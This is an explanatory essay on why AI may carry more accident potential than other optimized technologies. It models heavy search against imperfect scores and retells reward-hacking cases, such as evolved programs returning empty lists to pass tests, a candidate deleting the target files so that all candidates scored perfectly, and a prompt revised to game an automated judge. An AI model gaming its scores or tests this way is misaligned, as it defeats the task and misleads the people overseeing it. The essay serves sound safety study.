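# What distinguishes AI from other optimized technologies in accident potential

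## The comparison and its two axes

Engineers can design a product, working out each part from what they know of the materials, or they can search for it by producing many candidates, scoring them, and keeping or adjusting the best. Most manufactured goods are designed. A smaller group, *optimized technologies*, comes from search. It includes modern artificial intelligence (AI), programs and circuits evolved with genetic algorithms, many medicines, and a good deal of automated trading. People in the older fields have decades of experience with products that worked before anyone knew how. Whether that experience applies to AI depends on whether AI resembles those products in the respects that cause accidents. Two respects seem especially relevant: how much searching goes into a product, and how much of the scoring takes place in the real world.

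### Design and search

Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* that designers generally build an artifact together with a simple and accurate story about it, and that other people then rely on the story without re-examining the artifact. Someone building a garden shed, for example, knows a few things about a two-by-four (it will hold up a roof, it can be cut at any angle, it does not bend) and can ignore how the mill sawed it or how the shop priced it. Designers alternate between construction, where they join pieces until something works, and factorization, where they rearrange the result into parts that each have a short description. A car is divided this way into engine, wheels and transmission, and the engine is divided into smaller parts.

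Search can improve a design without anyone needing to know why a change helps. The blogger gaddeswarup (2012), in *From The End Of Evolution?*, quotes the biologist Steve Jones on a team that had almost despaired of improving a nozzle and asked some biologists for help. The biologists made ten copies with small random changes, such as a different length, a wider hole or a few grooves inside. One copy worked a percent or two better than the original, so they made ten variants of it and tested again. After 45 generations, the nozzle worked many times better than the first.

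Flint calls search "construction without factorization" and argues that its products are usually hard to understand because very few of the artifacts that could do a job have a tidy internal structure. Trial and error works just as well without one and never selects for comprehensibility, so it will almost certainly produce something untidy. This matters when somebody has to decide whether to trust the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft partly on flight tests and partly on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. A product of search comes with no such description, leaving only tests, which Flint thinks are enough on their own only for simple artifacts.

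The two methods overlap more than the shed and the nozzle suggest. Designers often search for components, and people design the search procedures. Search can also produce something readable if people restrict it to readable candidates. Flint discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose laboratory uses optimization to find short lists of if-then rules that a person can check line by line. Rudin conjectures that such models could replace most opaque ones with little or no loss of accuracy. If she is right, the opacity of searched products depends heavily on what people choose to search over.

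### Scores, surprises and accidents

The *score* is the number a search uses to rank its candidates. Genetic algorithm researchers call it fitness, and AI researchers often call it reward. The score is the search's only source of information about what its makers want, so a gap between the two matters a great deal. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

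A *surprise* is a result of search that its designers did not expect. This definition follows Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), who stress in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that surprise is a fact about the experimenter's state of mind. People can be surprised by an algorithm they wrote themselves because, for many programs, the only way to find out the result is to run them. A surprise need not be harmful. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that shocked expert players, some of whom suspected an operator's mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, as one of the program's developers recalls in an interview that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) reprint in *AI Finds A Way*.

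An *accident*, by contrast, always involves unintended harm from a product its makers meant to be useful. This usage in AI research goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They describe an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built and deployed for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results". They add that the problem arises in almost any engineering discipline, which makes a comparison across fields possible. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies their framework to a robot with an artificially evolved controller, and Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, brought the term to policymakers. The term excludes deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write better letters.

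Most surprises never become accidents, because they happen in a laboratory or are welcome. *Accident potential* combines how likely accidents are with how much damage they could do. The two don't always go together, since a technology might fail often but do little damage, or almost never fail but do ruinous damage when it does.

### The first axis: how much search

The amount of search is how much selection went into a product. It can be counted in trials, such as the 450 nozzles that Jones's biologists tried, or in bits, where one bit is the selection needed to halve a set of candidates. Picking the best of ten nozzles amounts to about 3.3 bits, so 45 rounds amount to roughly 150. Neither count suits the training of a neural network, which adjusts a single candidate a very large number of times and is usually measured by computation. Comparisons between fields on this axis are therefore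 rough, and can distinguish hundreds of trials from astronomically many but not much finer differences.

More search changes the kind of result people should expect, as well as its quality. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates this with random numbers. A single draw from a bell curve lands more than four standard deviations above the average about three times in 100,000. The largest of a million draws lands there almost every time. Heavy search therefore makes extreme candidates the normal outcome, and a slight error in the score, harmless when people choose among a handful of options, can determine which extreme candidate they get.

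### The second axis: how rich the feedback

*Real-world feedback* means scores that come from the product acting in the world, rather than from a simulation or a historical record. The engineer Hans-Paul Schwefel used it to optimize a jet nozzle (a different one from Jones's). Nobody had a simulation of the flow, so he assembled nozzles from conical pieces and tested them physically, looking for the most thrust. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* documents this classic experiment.

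Three things determine how rich such feedback is. *Fidelity* is how closely the score tracks what the designers care about. It was high in Schwefel's experiment because he wanted thrust and scored thrust. *Coverage* is how much of the range of conditions met in use is included when candidates are scored. The experiment was weaker here because Schwefel kept the starting conditions constant. *Delay* is the time between a candidate's action and the score that reflects its consequences, and it is negligible for a nozzle on a test bench.

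A system can be optimized in contact with the real world and still be scored by a measure that does not faithfully reflect what its designers want. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. Even in a real office, it could score well by disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess. The paper also considers how the robot could learn to throw away a stray candy wrapper, which is probably rubbish, but not a stray phone. The reliable check is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but the trainers cannot do that after every action. The most accurate score is often impractical to use regularly, so training relies mostly on an easier substitute.

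Coverage can fail even where fidelity is perfect. Flint describes training a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers. The trainer knows exactly what a correct answer looks like and can generate endless examples. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would refuse to stake lives on it, because the tests contain some longest list and some largest number, and nobody has checked beyond those. The cleaning robot has the same problem when habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

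Delay is dangerous mostly because it allows more harm to occur before the score reflects it. If harm takes five years to show up in the score, the product may be in use everywhere by the time the first bad score arrives.

The two axes conflict, so a field will probably have extensive search or extensive real-world testing, but seldom both. The main reason is the difficulty of scoring candidates. *MadEvolve* (2026), a study of trading systems that a language model improves by repeated trial, points out that a search can run unattended on a vast scale when a computer can score each candidate automatically, but that most real-world problems offer no such score. Somebody had to make and test all 450 of the biologists' nozzles. Simulating a nozzle takes only a moment of computer time, but the score is then only as good as the simulation.

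### Five fields

Genetic algorithms imitate breeding inside a computer. The program copies candidates, makes random changes, and uses the highest scorers to produce the next generation, much as horse breeders pair their fastest animals. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, researchers who want a walking robot might search over control programs and score each by how far the robot, usually a simulated one, travels before it falls.

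Evolved hardware applies the same procedure to physical devices. Each candidate is a configuration of a real circuit. The experimenter loads it onto the chip and scores it by measuring what the circuit does, so every trial takes time on the hardware.

Drug discovery is a search over molecules. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models this kind of innovation as a costly, multi-stage search over a vast range of combinations. Researchers score a molecule first by its effect on a target in a laboratory test, later by its effects in animals, and finally by the health of patients in clinical trials. Very few candidates reach clinical trials, which provide the most faithful score.

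In algorithmic trading, firms and researchers search over rules for buying and selling and over the settings of those rules. Profit and loss gives the score, sometimes with measures of forecasting accuracy or of the cost of carrying out trades. Markets supply such numbers in abundance, but a developer usually computes them first on past prices, where a rule can look good by luck alone. *MadEvolve* puts the worry as a question: "are we doing research, or are we p-hacking?" (P-hacking means trying analyses until one of them seems significant.)

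The AI discussed here is produced by a search over the numerical settings of a neural network. In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore likens the search procedure, gradient descent, to natural selection because both climb toward better scores by small local steps. But gradient descent computes which small change would help, whereas evolution finds it by chance. Dharna and colleagues describe how developers first train a model on enormous amounts of internet data, then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. The first stage scores the model on how well it predicts the data, and the second on whether it earns the reward. How much of this counts as real-world feedback is open to dispute.

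### The argument and its rival

Put together, the two axes suggest an argument that AI is a special case.

1. Search finds solutions that nobody understands.
2. Rich real-world feedback makes such solutions work outside the laboratory, so that people come to use and depend on them.
3. Other optimized technologies have had only one of the two in quantity, either heavy search or rich feedback.
4. AI has both.
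5. Therefore AI has unusual accident potential: its products are capable enough to be everywhere and opaque enough to fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

The same facts also support a rival reading, in which a technology with rich feedback should have fewer accidents because its faults show up early, while they are easy to fix. On this view, the dangerous product is one that was heavily optimized against a poor simulation and not used in the real world until its release. Flint's *Alignment versus AI alignment* describes how feedback helps in institutions. Founders and lawmakers start with a crude goal, watch what the company or the economy does under it, and correct the goal in response. Flint adds that people can't correct their aims in time if the system develops too fast, as sometimes happens to the founders of fast-growing companies.

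Both readings are consistent with feedback removing faults that lower the score. They differ over faults that don't affect the score, because it measures the wrong thing, the conditions that trigger the fault never came up, or the harm arrives late. More feedback of the same kind won't remove these faults, and success on everything else encourages people to rely on the product more. It also matters who receives the feedback. Doctors in a clinical trial read the results and can stop the drug, whereas in an automated training run the score can be used for the next adjustment without anyone looking at what produced it.

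The two-axis argument has no single author. The closest published argument is in Grace, Young and Hart (2024), *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). It has four steps: (1) people have mostly developed technology by understanding its mechanisms; (2) AI developers instead modify random systems repeatedly in the direction of desired behavior; (3) systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences; and (4) if such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic. This version does not involve feedback. The paper offers drug development as a counterexample to its own first step, because that too seems to rely on trial and error with little understanding of mechanism. A summary in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that people have long used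 and improved biological products without understanding how they work. The two-axis argument is partly meant to answer these counterexamples. It allows that opaque technology is common, but holds that combining opacity with heavy search and rich feedback is new. Medicine can also support the other side, since doctors who know that they do not fully understand a treatment proceed cautiously, through trials.

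The first premise is probably too strong. It holds well in some places outside the five fields. According to *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (2026), optimized devices for handling light at very small scales often have irregular "Swiss-cheese" patterns, and people understand them so poorly that it can be unclear whether a design would tolerate small imperfections. But people do sometimes come to understand what an optimizer found. Professional Go players now study opening patterns that an AI program discovered without human teaching. A weaker premise, that nobody understands the solution when it first works, is easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument as long as people put the product to use before they understand it.

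Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, instead attribute AI's distinctiveness to a combination of properties in the finished system, including planning, generalization across tasks, tool use, and the ease of running it at scale. If they are right, an AI system with those properties would be hazardous whatever mixture of search and feedback produced it, and a drug or a trading rule without them would be a poor guide to its dangers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because developers produced these systems' ability to plan and generalize through search rather than writing it by hand.

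## What theory says about heavy search on an imperfect score

Heavy search reliably finds candidates with extreme scores. How good those candidates are depends on how closely the score tracks their *true value*, meaning whatever the designers care about. In the simplest mathematical model, an imperfect score wastes part of the search and overstates the winner's true value. More search never makes the result worse in that model, but it can under less convenient assumptions.

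### The best of N candidates

Suppose that a search picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, each of which has a score S and a true value V. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, so that an average candidate has zero of each. Suppose also that S and V are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that plotting one against the other gives an elliptical cloud. Their correlation, r, is 1 if the score tracks value perfectly and 0 if it is useless. The value of any candidate then splits into two parts:

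V = r × S + √(1 − r²) × Z

Z is everything about the candidate that the score misses, and it is independent of S, so it still averages zero when the highest-scoring candidate is picked. The winner's expected true value is therefore r × m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.

| Candidates (N) | Expected top score, m(N) | Expected true value at r = 0.5 | Expected true value at r = 0.8 |
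|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

Searching a thousand candidates with the better score yields a winner of higher value (2.59) than searching a million with the worse one (2.43), because m(N) grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the winner's value by 1.5, and so does raising r from 0.5 to 0.75. Pharmaceutical researchers therefore have good reason to care about predictive validity, by which they mean a similar correlation.

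*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a theorem of much the same form for systems that learn by imitating their own successful attempts. If the trainers use a substitute definition of success, the improvement is multiplied by the substitute's correlation with the real objective and by a term for how sharply the substitute separates good actions from bad. A less faithful score can therefore be the better choice if it separates them much more sharply.

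### The optimizer's curse

The winner's score also tends to overstate what the winner is worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest one favors options whose errors happened to be positive. In the paper's simplest illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

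The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three units apart. At three units apart, the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

The N-candidate model gives the size of the curse for larger searches. If the score is the true value plus an independent error, in the same units, then on average the winner's score is m(N)/r and its true value is r × m(N), so only r² of its apparent lead over the average is real. With a million candidates and r = 0.5, the winner appears to be 9.72 standard deviations better than average but is really 2.43 better. More search increases both numbers in proportion, so the gap widens while the real share stays at a quarter. Traders who pick rules by their results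 on past prices know a version of this as backtest overfitting.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it, with noisier estimates shrunk more. In the model above, that means multiplying every score by r². This keeps people from overestimating the winner, but it doesn't find them a better one. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves the ranking unchanged.

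### Measuring the search

*Optimization & AI Risk* describes optimization as squeezing the world into improbable states. Bits of selection measure how improbable those states are. Choosing one candidate out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is about 10 for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. Searching a thousand times as many candidates therefore adds only about 10 bits.

Selection accumulates bits much faster over repeated rounds than in a single batch because each round starts from the previous winner. If the biologists with the nozzle had made all 450 variants of the original at once and kept the best, they would have applied 8.8 bits of selection instead of about 150. Matching their 45 rounds of ten in a single round would have taken 10⁴⁵ nozzles. If the improvements add up and each round offers as much variation as the last, the expected gain in score is 45 × 1.54, or about 69 standard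 deviations of a single round's variation, compared with about 3 for the single batch. Real searches gain less because useful variation runs out.

Whether errors accumulate along with the gains depends on whether they are random or systematic. If a thrust gauge's errors are random, each test draws a new one, and a nozzle that was lucky in one round gains no advantage from it in the next. But if the gauge reads too high whenever a nozzle vibrates, the descendants of a vibrating nozzle will tend to vibrate too, and every round will favor a little more vibration. Long searches are therefore fairly good at averaging out noise and very good at finding systematic faults in the score.

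AI researchers often use a slightly different measure for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring program keeps the best. They ask how far the distribution of winning answers diverges from the distribution of ordinary ones, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The usual formula is

log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. It comes from the winner's percentile, u. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any percentile, whereas the winner's has density N × u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives the formula. For N = 1,000 the result is 5.9, or 8.5 in bits. This is about 1.4 bits less than log₂ N, because the best of a thousand answers does not always come from the top thousandth.

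The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most pick the better answer every time, so the divergence can't exceed one bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that samples are unlikely to repeat.

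### Four ways for a score to fail

So far, the score has had the same relationship to value everywhere, and selection has only favored options whose errors happened to raise their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this *regressional* Goodhart and describe it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest players will be better than average but usually not the best.

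In *extremal* Goodhart, the search moves into a region where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the designers fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, and the terms they left out become large in extreme ones. In other cases, the world works differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for, which breaks the usual link between measured speed and damage.

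*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone's action on the system breaks the link between the score and the goal. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strong can slow the wind. The crudest version is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises students' test scores by changing the grades, without the students learning anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it.

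The formula r × m(N) covers only the regressional kind. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind the easiest to beat, since Bayesian correction handles it. It considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about correlations. One measured on ordinary candidates is only limited evidence about what will happen when a search maximizes the score. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how misleading it can be. A language model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

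| Answer | How often the model gives it | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary output, score and value have a correlation of about 0.88, which is high by the standards of most fields. But the answer with the highest score is the worst of the three. An answer picked at random is worth 0.74 on average. The best of four by score is worth 0.84, because the search usually finds A and seldom finds C. More search then lowers the value, which the correlation does not indicate. The value is 0.81 with ten samples, less than that of a random pick with nineteen, and 0.47 with a hundred.

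*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that whether best-of-N selection finds a rare exploit depends on how often the underlying system produces it and how many samples one draws. An exploit that turns up once in fifty attempts is a problem for anybody who takes a hundred samples, while one that turns up once in a billion matters only for very heavy search and is unlikely to appear in ordinary testing.

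### Errors with heavy tails

The score can also fail without any exploit if its errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are distributed this way, unlike heights. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

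*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy and the value's is sufficiently lighter, then as the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the candidates that pass it falls back to the average for all candidates, because the top scores come almost entirely from error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

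The difference is large at realistic search sizes. Suppose the true value follows a standard bell curve and the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The correlation between score and value is then exactly 0.5, as in one column of the first table. With normal errors, that correlation gave the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates an expected value of 1.62, and the highest-scoring of a million 2.43. With the heavy-tailed error, those expected values fall to about 0.35 and 0.03. The winner of the larger search typically has a score above 100, nearly all of it error.

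Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a learned score usually penalize it for diverging from the original model, hoping to stay where the score is reliable. When the score's error is heavy-tailed, some models can get an arbitrarily high average score while diverging almost not at all from the original and providing no more value. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output whose score is far too high.

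Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have tails like this. They ran two open reward models (programs trained to predict how people would rate a text) on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, but the team could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Capping the score would guarantee a light tail, but it can create a new fault. If a trading program's rewards are capped, for example, losses past a certain size all count the same.

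Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, because the errors may depend on value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the score is exactly right for unusually good or bad candidates and noisy for middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, but the very highest scores still go to middling candidates with lucky errors, whose value is at most one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why reward models have failed under heavy optimization in experiments even though their scores look light-tailed.

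El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which overoptimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that a score's error is independent of the value it is meant to measure. If error and value both follow bell curves and value varies more, value keeps rising with the score however the two are related. Among the top scorers, though, the correlation between score and value shrinks toward zero, so the score becomes nearly useless for choosing between them. The paper also gives an example in which errors are heavy-tailed and low-value candidates tend to have the largest ones. In that case, value falls toward its minimum as the search intensifies. With one choice of settings, raising the required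 score tenfold cuts value to a hundredth.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A *proxy* is a score that stands in for true value. Some errors in a proxy are harmless. Wahi notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the ranking stays the same. Preserving the ranking is enough when the search picks the best of a batch, but it may not be enough for gradient-based training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that errors can slow training even if they preserve the ranking, and that a system can be stuck on mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. Ranking accuracy is therefore an incomplete test of a proxy's quality.

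Other theorems concern how strongly to optimize. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers methods in which a single parameter controls the strength of optimization. Under fairly general conditions, true value changes direction at most once as this parameter increases. If it rises at first, it either keeps rising or peaks once and then falls. Developers could easily stop at the peak if they could observe true value, but they usually monitor the score, which keeps rising past the peak. They therefore need a separate measure of value that the search does not use.

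Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N selection can fall short of a good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/N + √(N × ε²)

where C is larger if the model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the typical error of the score on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks with more samples because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because the search reaches rarer answers, on which the score may be badly wrong. The best N is therefore finite, and it depends on the quality of the score. Cutting the error to an eighth allows about four times as many samples and reduces the guaranteed shortfall to about a quarter.

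Huang and colleagues also prove that a different selection rule avoids the decline. It limits how much extra weight any high-scoring answer can get compared with how often the model would ordinarily produce it. Under this rule, drawing more samples past a certain point does no harm, and with the right settings an eighth of the error means an eighth of the shortfall. Heavy search therefore leads to overoptimization when it always takes the top scorer, but it doesn't have to under other selection rules.

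*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies similar caution during training. It trains a system against all plausible scores, meaning those sufficiently correlated with the true one, so that the system no longer benefits from exploiting the quirks of any single score. However, the guarantees of both methods depend on the size of the error or the strength of the correlation, which developers must estimate from ordinary candidates.

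*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes two older lines of work on the limits of proxies. Skalse and colleagues proved conditions under which an optimizer cannot hack a proxy at all, and Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimizing a score with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in qualities that the score leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information about what people want is enough to build a proxy that improves on the starting point, if the optimization is weak enough.

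### Two effects of real-world feedback

Real-world feedback usually raises r, since measured thrust is better evidence of a nozzle's performance than simulated thrust. But it also puts candidates in contact with whatever produces the score, such as a gauge, a power supply, a human rater or the other traders in a market, and metric manipulation is impossible without that contact. A trading rule can move prices when it trades live, but not when it is tested on last year's prices. *Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) calls the general problem the process limit, meaning that optimizing can change the system, or even the standard by which people judge it.

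A small extension of the first model shows when each effect dominates. Suppose a fraction p of candidates contain an exploit that guarantees the top score but leaves their true value at the average, which is zero. A search of N candidates includes at least one with the exploit with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and in that case it picks an exploiting candidate. The winner's expected true value is therefore about (1 − q) × r × m(N).

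A real test with r = 0.8, in which one candidate in a million has an exploit, beats a simulation with r = 0.5 and no exploits when the search is small, but loses when it is large. With a thousand candidates, the real test gives 2.59 and the simulation 1.62. With a million, the search hits an exploit 63% of the time, and the real test gives only 1.43 against the simulation's 2.43. The two break even at about 470,000 candidates. In general, the real test does better as long as q, the chance that the search hits an exploit, is less than 1 − (r in simulation)/(r in the real test). If exploits are rare, the number of candidates must therefore stay well below 1/p, where p is the fraction of candidates with an exploit. The real test loses its advantage sooner if exploits do damage rather than merely waste the search.

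These numbers make the simulation look better than it is, because simulators have bugs that a search can also exploit. Physical testing rules out some of these exploits, since a real nozzle can't get thrust from a rounding error. The comparison therefore depends on which setting has more exploits that the search can reach. Repeated rounds bring more exploits within reach, because a candidate halfway to an exploit may already score slightly better than its rivals, and the next round starts from that candidate.

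People can lower p, and so change the balance, by inspecting winners and repairing the score. The optimistic view of rich feedback relies on these repairs, which work if there are few exploits or if the first ones do little harm. Wahi warns that each repair also changes the target, and that later optimization adapts to the new one.

### From a gap to a harm

None of these results measures how bad an overoptimized product would be. In the model, zero is the value of an average candidate, which could be a mediocre nozzle or a poisonous molecule. Kwa and colleagues call an outcome "catastrophic" when it is no better than skipping the optimization. In Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, the chooser is disappointed by 0.85 but loses nothing, because all three options had the same value. Wahi reports a similar case from practice. A revised prompt raised an automated judge's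 approval rate for an AI system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change.

Marklund and colleagues derive catastrophe, but its severity comes from their assumptions. They assume that doing nothing useful is fairly safe and that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great competence leads to something far worse. In their example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one maximizing a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so. Given this assumption, they prove that a proxy safe enough for a highly capable optimizer must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want, because safe outcomes are rare and the designer must also specify alternatives in case the preferred ones are unattainable.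 The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, can't be used to infer the value of others. If human preferences generalize better than that, the proxy could need much less information.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews the main papers on Goodhart's law and finds that none tries to identify models informative about extinction-level harm. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized hard, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. A faulty nozzle and a faulty program controlling a power grid could have the same r, N and error distribution. How much harm each does depends on what it controls and how many people rely on it, which the formulas leave out.

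## Genetic algorithms: experiments in simulation

Researchers who use genetic algorithms have long used extensive search to optimize imperfect scores. Some of their surprising results came from scores that rewarded the wrong thing, and others came from simulated worlds that behaved differently from the real one. Real-world feedback would have exposed the faulty simulators but not most of the faulty scores.

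### How a genetic algorithm works

Suppose a researcher wants a simulated robot to walk, and 20 numbers determine how it moves its joints. A genetic algorithm could look for good numbers like this:

1. Create a population of 200 candidates, each a list of 20 random numbers.
2. Score each candidate by running the simulated robot for ten simulated seconds and recording how far it gets.
3. Select the top tenth as parents.
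4. Make each child by crossover, for example by taking the first eight numbers from one parent and the last twelve from another.
5. Mutate the children by changing a few of their numbers slightly at random.
6. Replace the old population with the children and return to step 2.

Mutation introduces new features, and crossover can combine useful features that arose in different families. The details vary between real systems, and many evolve whole programs or body shapes instead of lists of numbers.

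Running this for 500 generations takes 100,000 trials. Keeping the top tenth applies about 3.3 bits of selection per generation, or roughly 1,700 bits over the run, compared with about 150 for the biologists' nozzle. If each simulated trial takes a tenth of a second, the search takes less than three hours. A physical robot that needed a minute per trial would take about ten weeks, running day and night, and would probably break.

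A genetic algorithm therefore searches extensively but gets almost no feedback from the real world. It tests candidates in a simulation, which is only as accurate and complete as its programmers made it.

### When the score was wrong

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount in their collection of anecdotes that the search produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to keep going. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to topple before the scoring began.

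The score didn't distinguish falling from walking. The simulated physics was good enough, and physical trials would not have helped, since a real tower also picks up speed as it falls.

In a later experiment, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and had to revise the scoring more than once. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, but some turned out to be tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. These had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked off, toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. The score looked like a success, and Krcah discovered the problem only when he watched them move.

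Software can exploit a score in the same way. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and it scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

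In a separate experiment, candidate programs were scored on how closely their output matched target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many obviously broken programs suddenly began to get perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare with, so every other candidate benefited too. Real-world testing makes this kind of metric manipulation possible, but here it happened entirely inside a computer and required only that the candidate have permission to delete files.

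### When the simulator was wrong

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the cable, the hook or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

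The solutions applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over, sometimes to zero. The simulator then recorded a landing with no stress. On a real ship, the same controller would have applied extreme force, roughly the opposite of what Feldt wanted. The score was sensible, since low force is desirable. Feldt traced the fault only because the results were suspiciously good.

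William Punch had a similar experience with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search looked for the arrangement with the lowest energy according to that model. The best arrangement had all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues class this as a faulty score, because the energy model was the score. But the model was wrong about physics, and no laboratory could have reproduced the result. It is also a good example of extremal Goodhart.

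A candidate design can make its own simulation less accurate and benefit from the errors. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by simulating small bodies in coarser, less accurate time steps. The search produced robots of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, which gave them free energy to vibrate across the floor.

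Evolved programs can find such faults even after people have missed them for years. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*, which people had played for decades. The program found a sequence of moves that completed the first level but did not advance the game to the next, so it kept scoring points. This raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

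### Ofria's digital organisms

Charles Ofria's experiment used digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. The experiment had no explicit score, but organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computational tasks.

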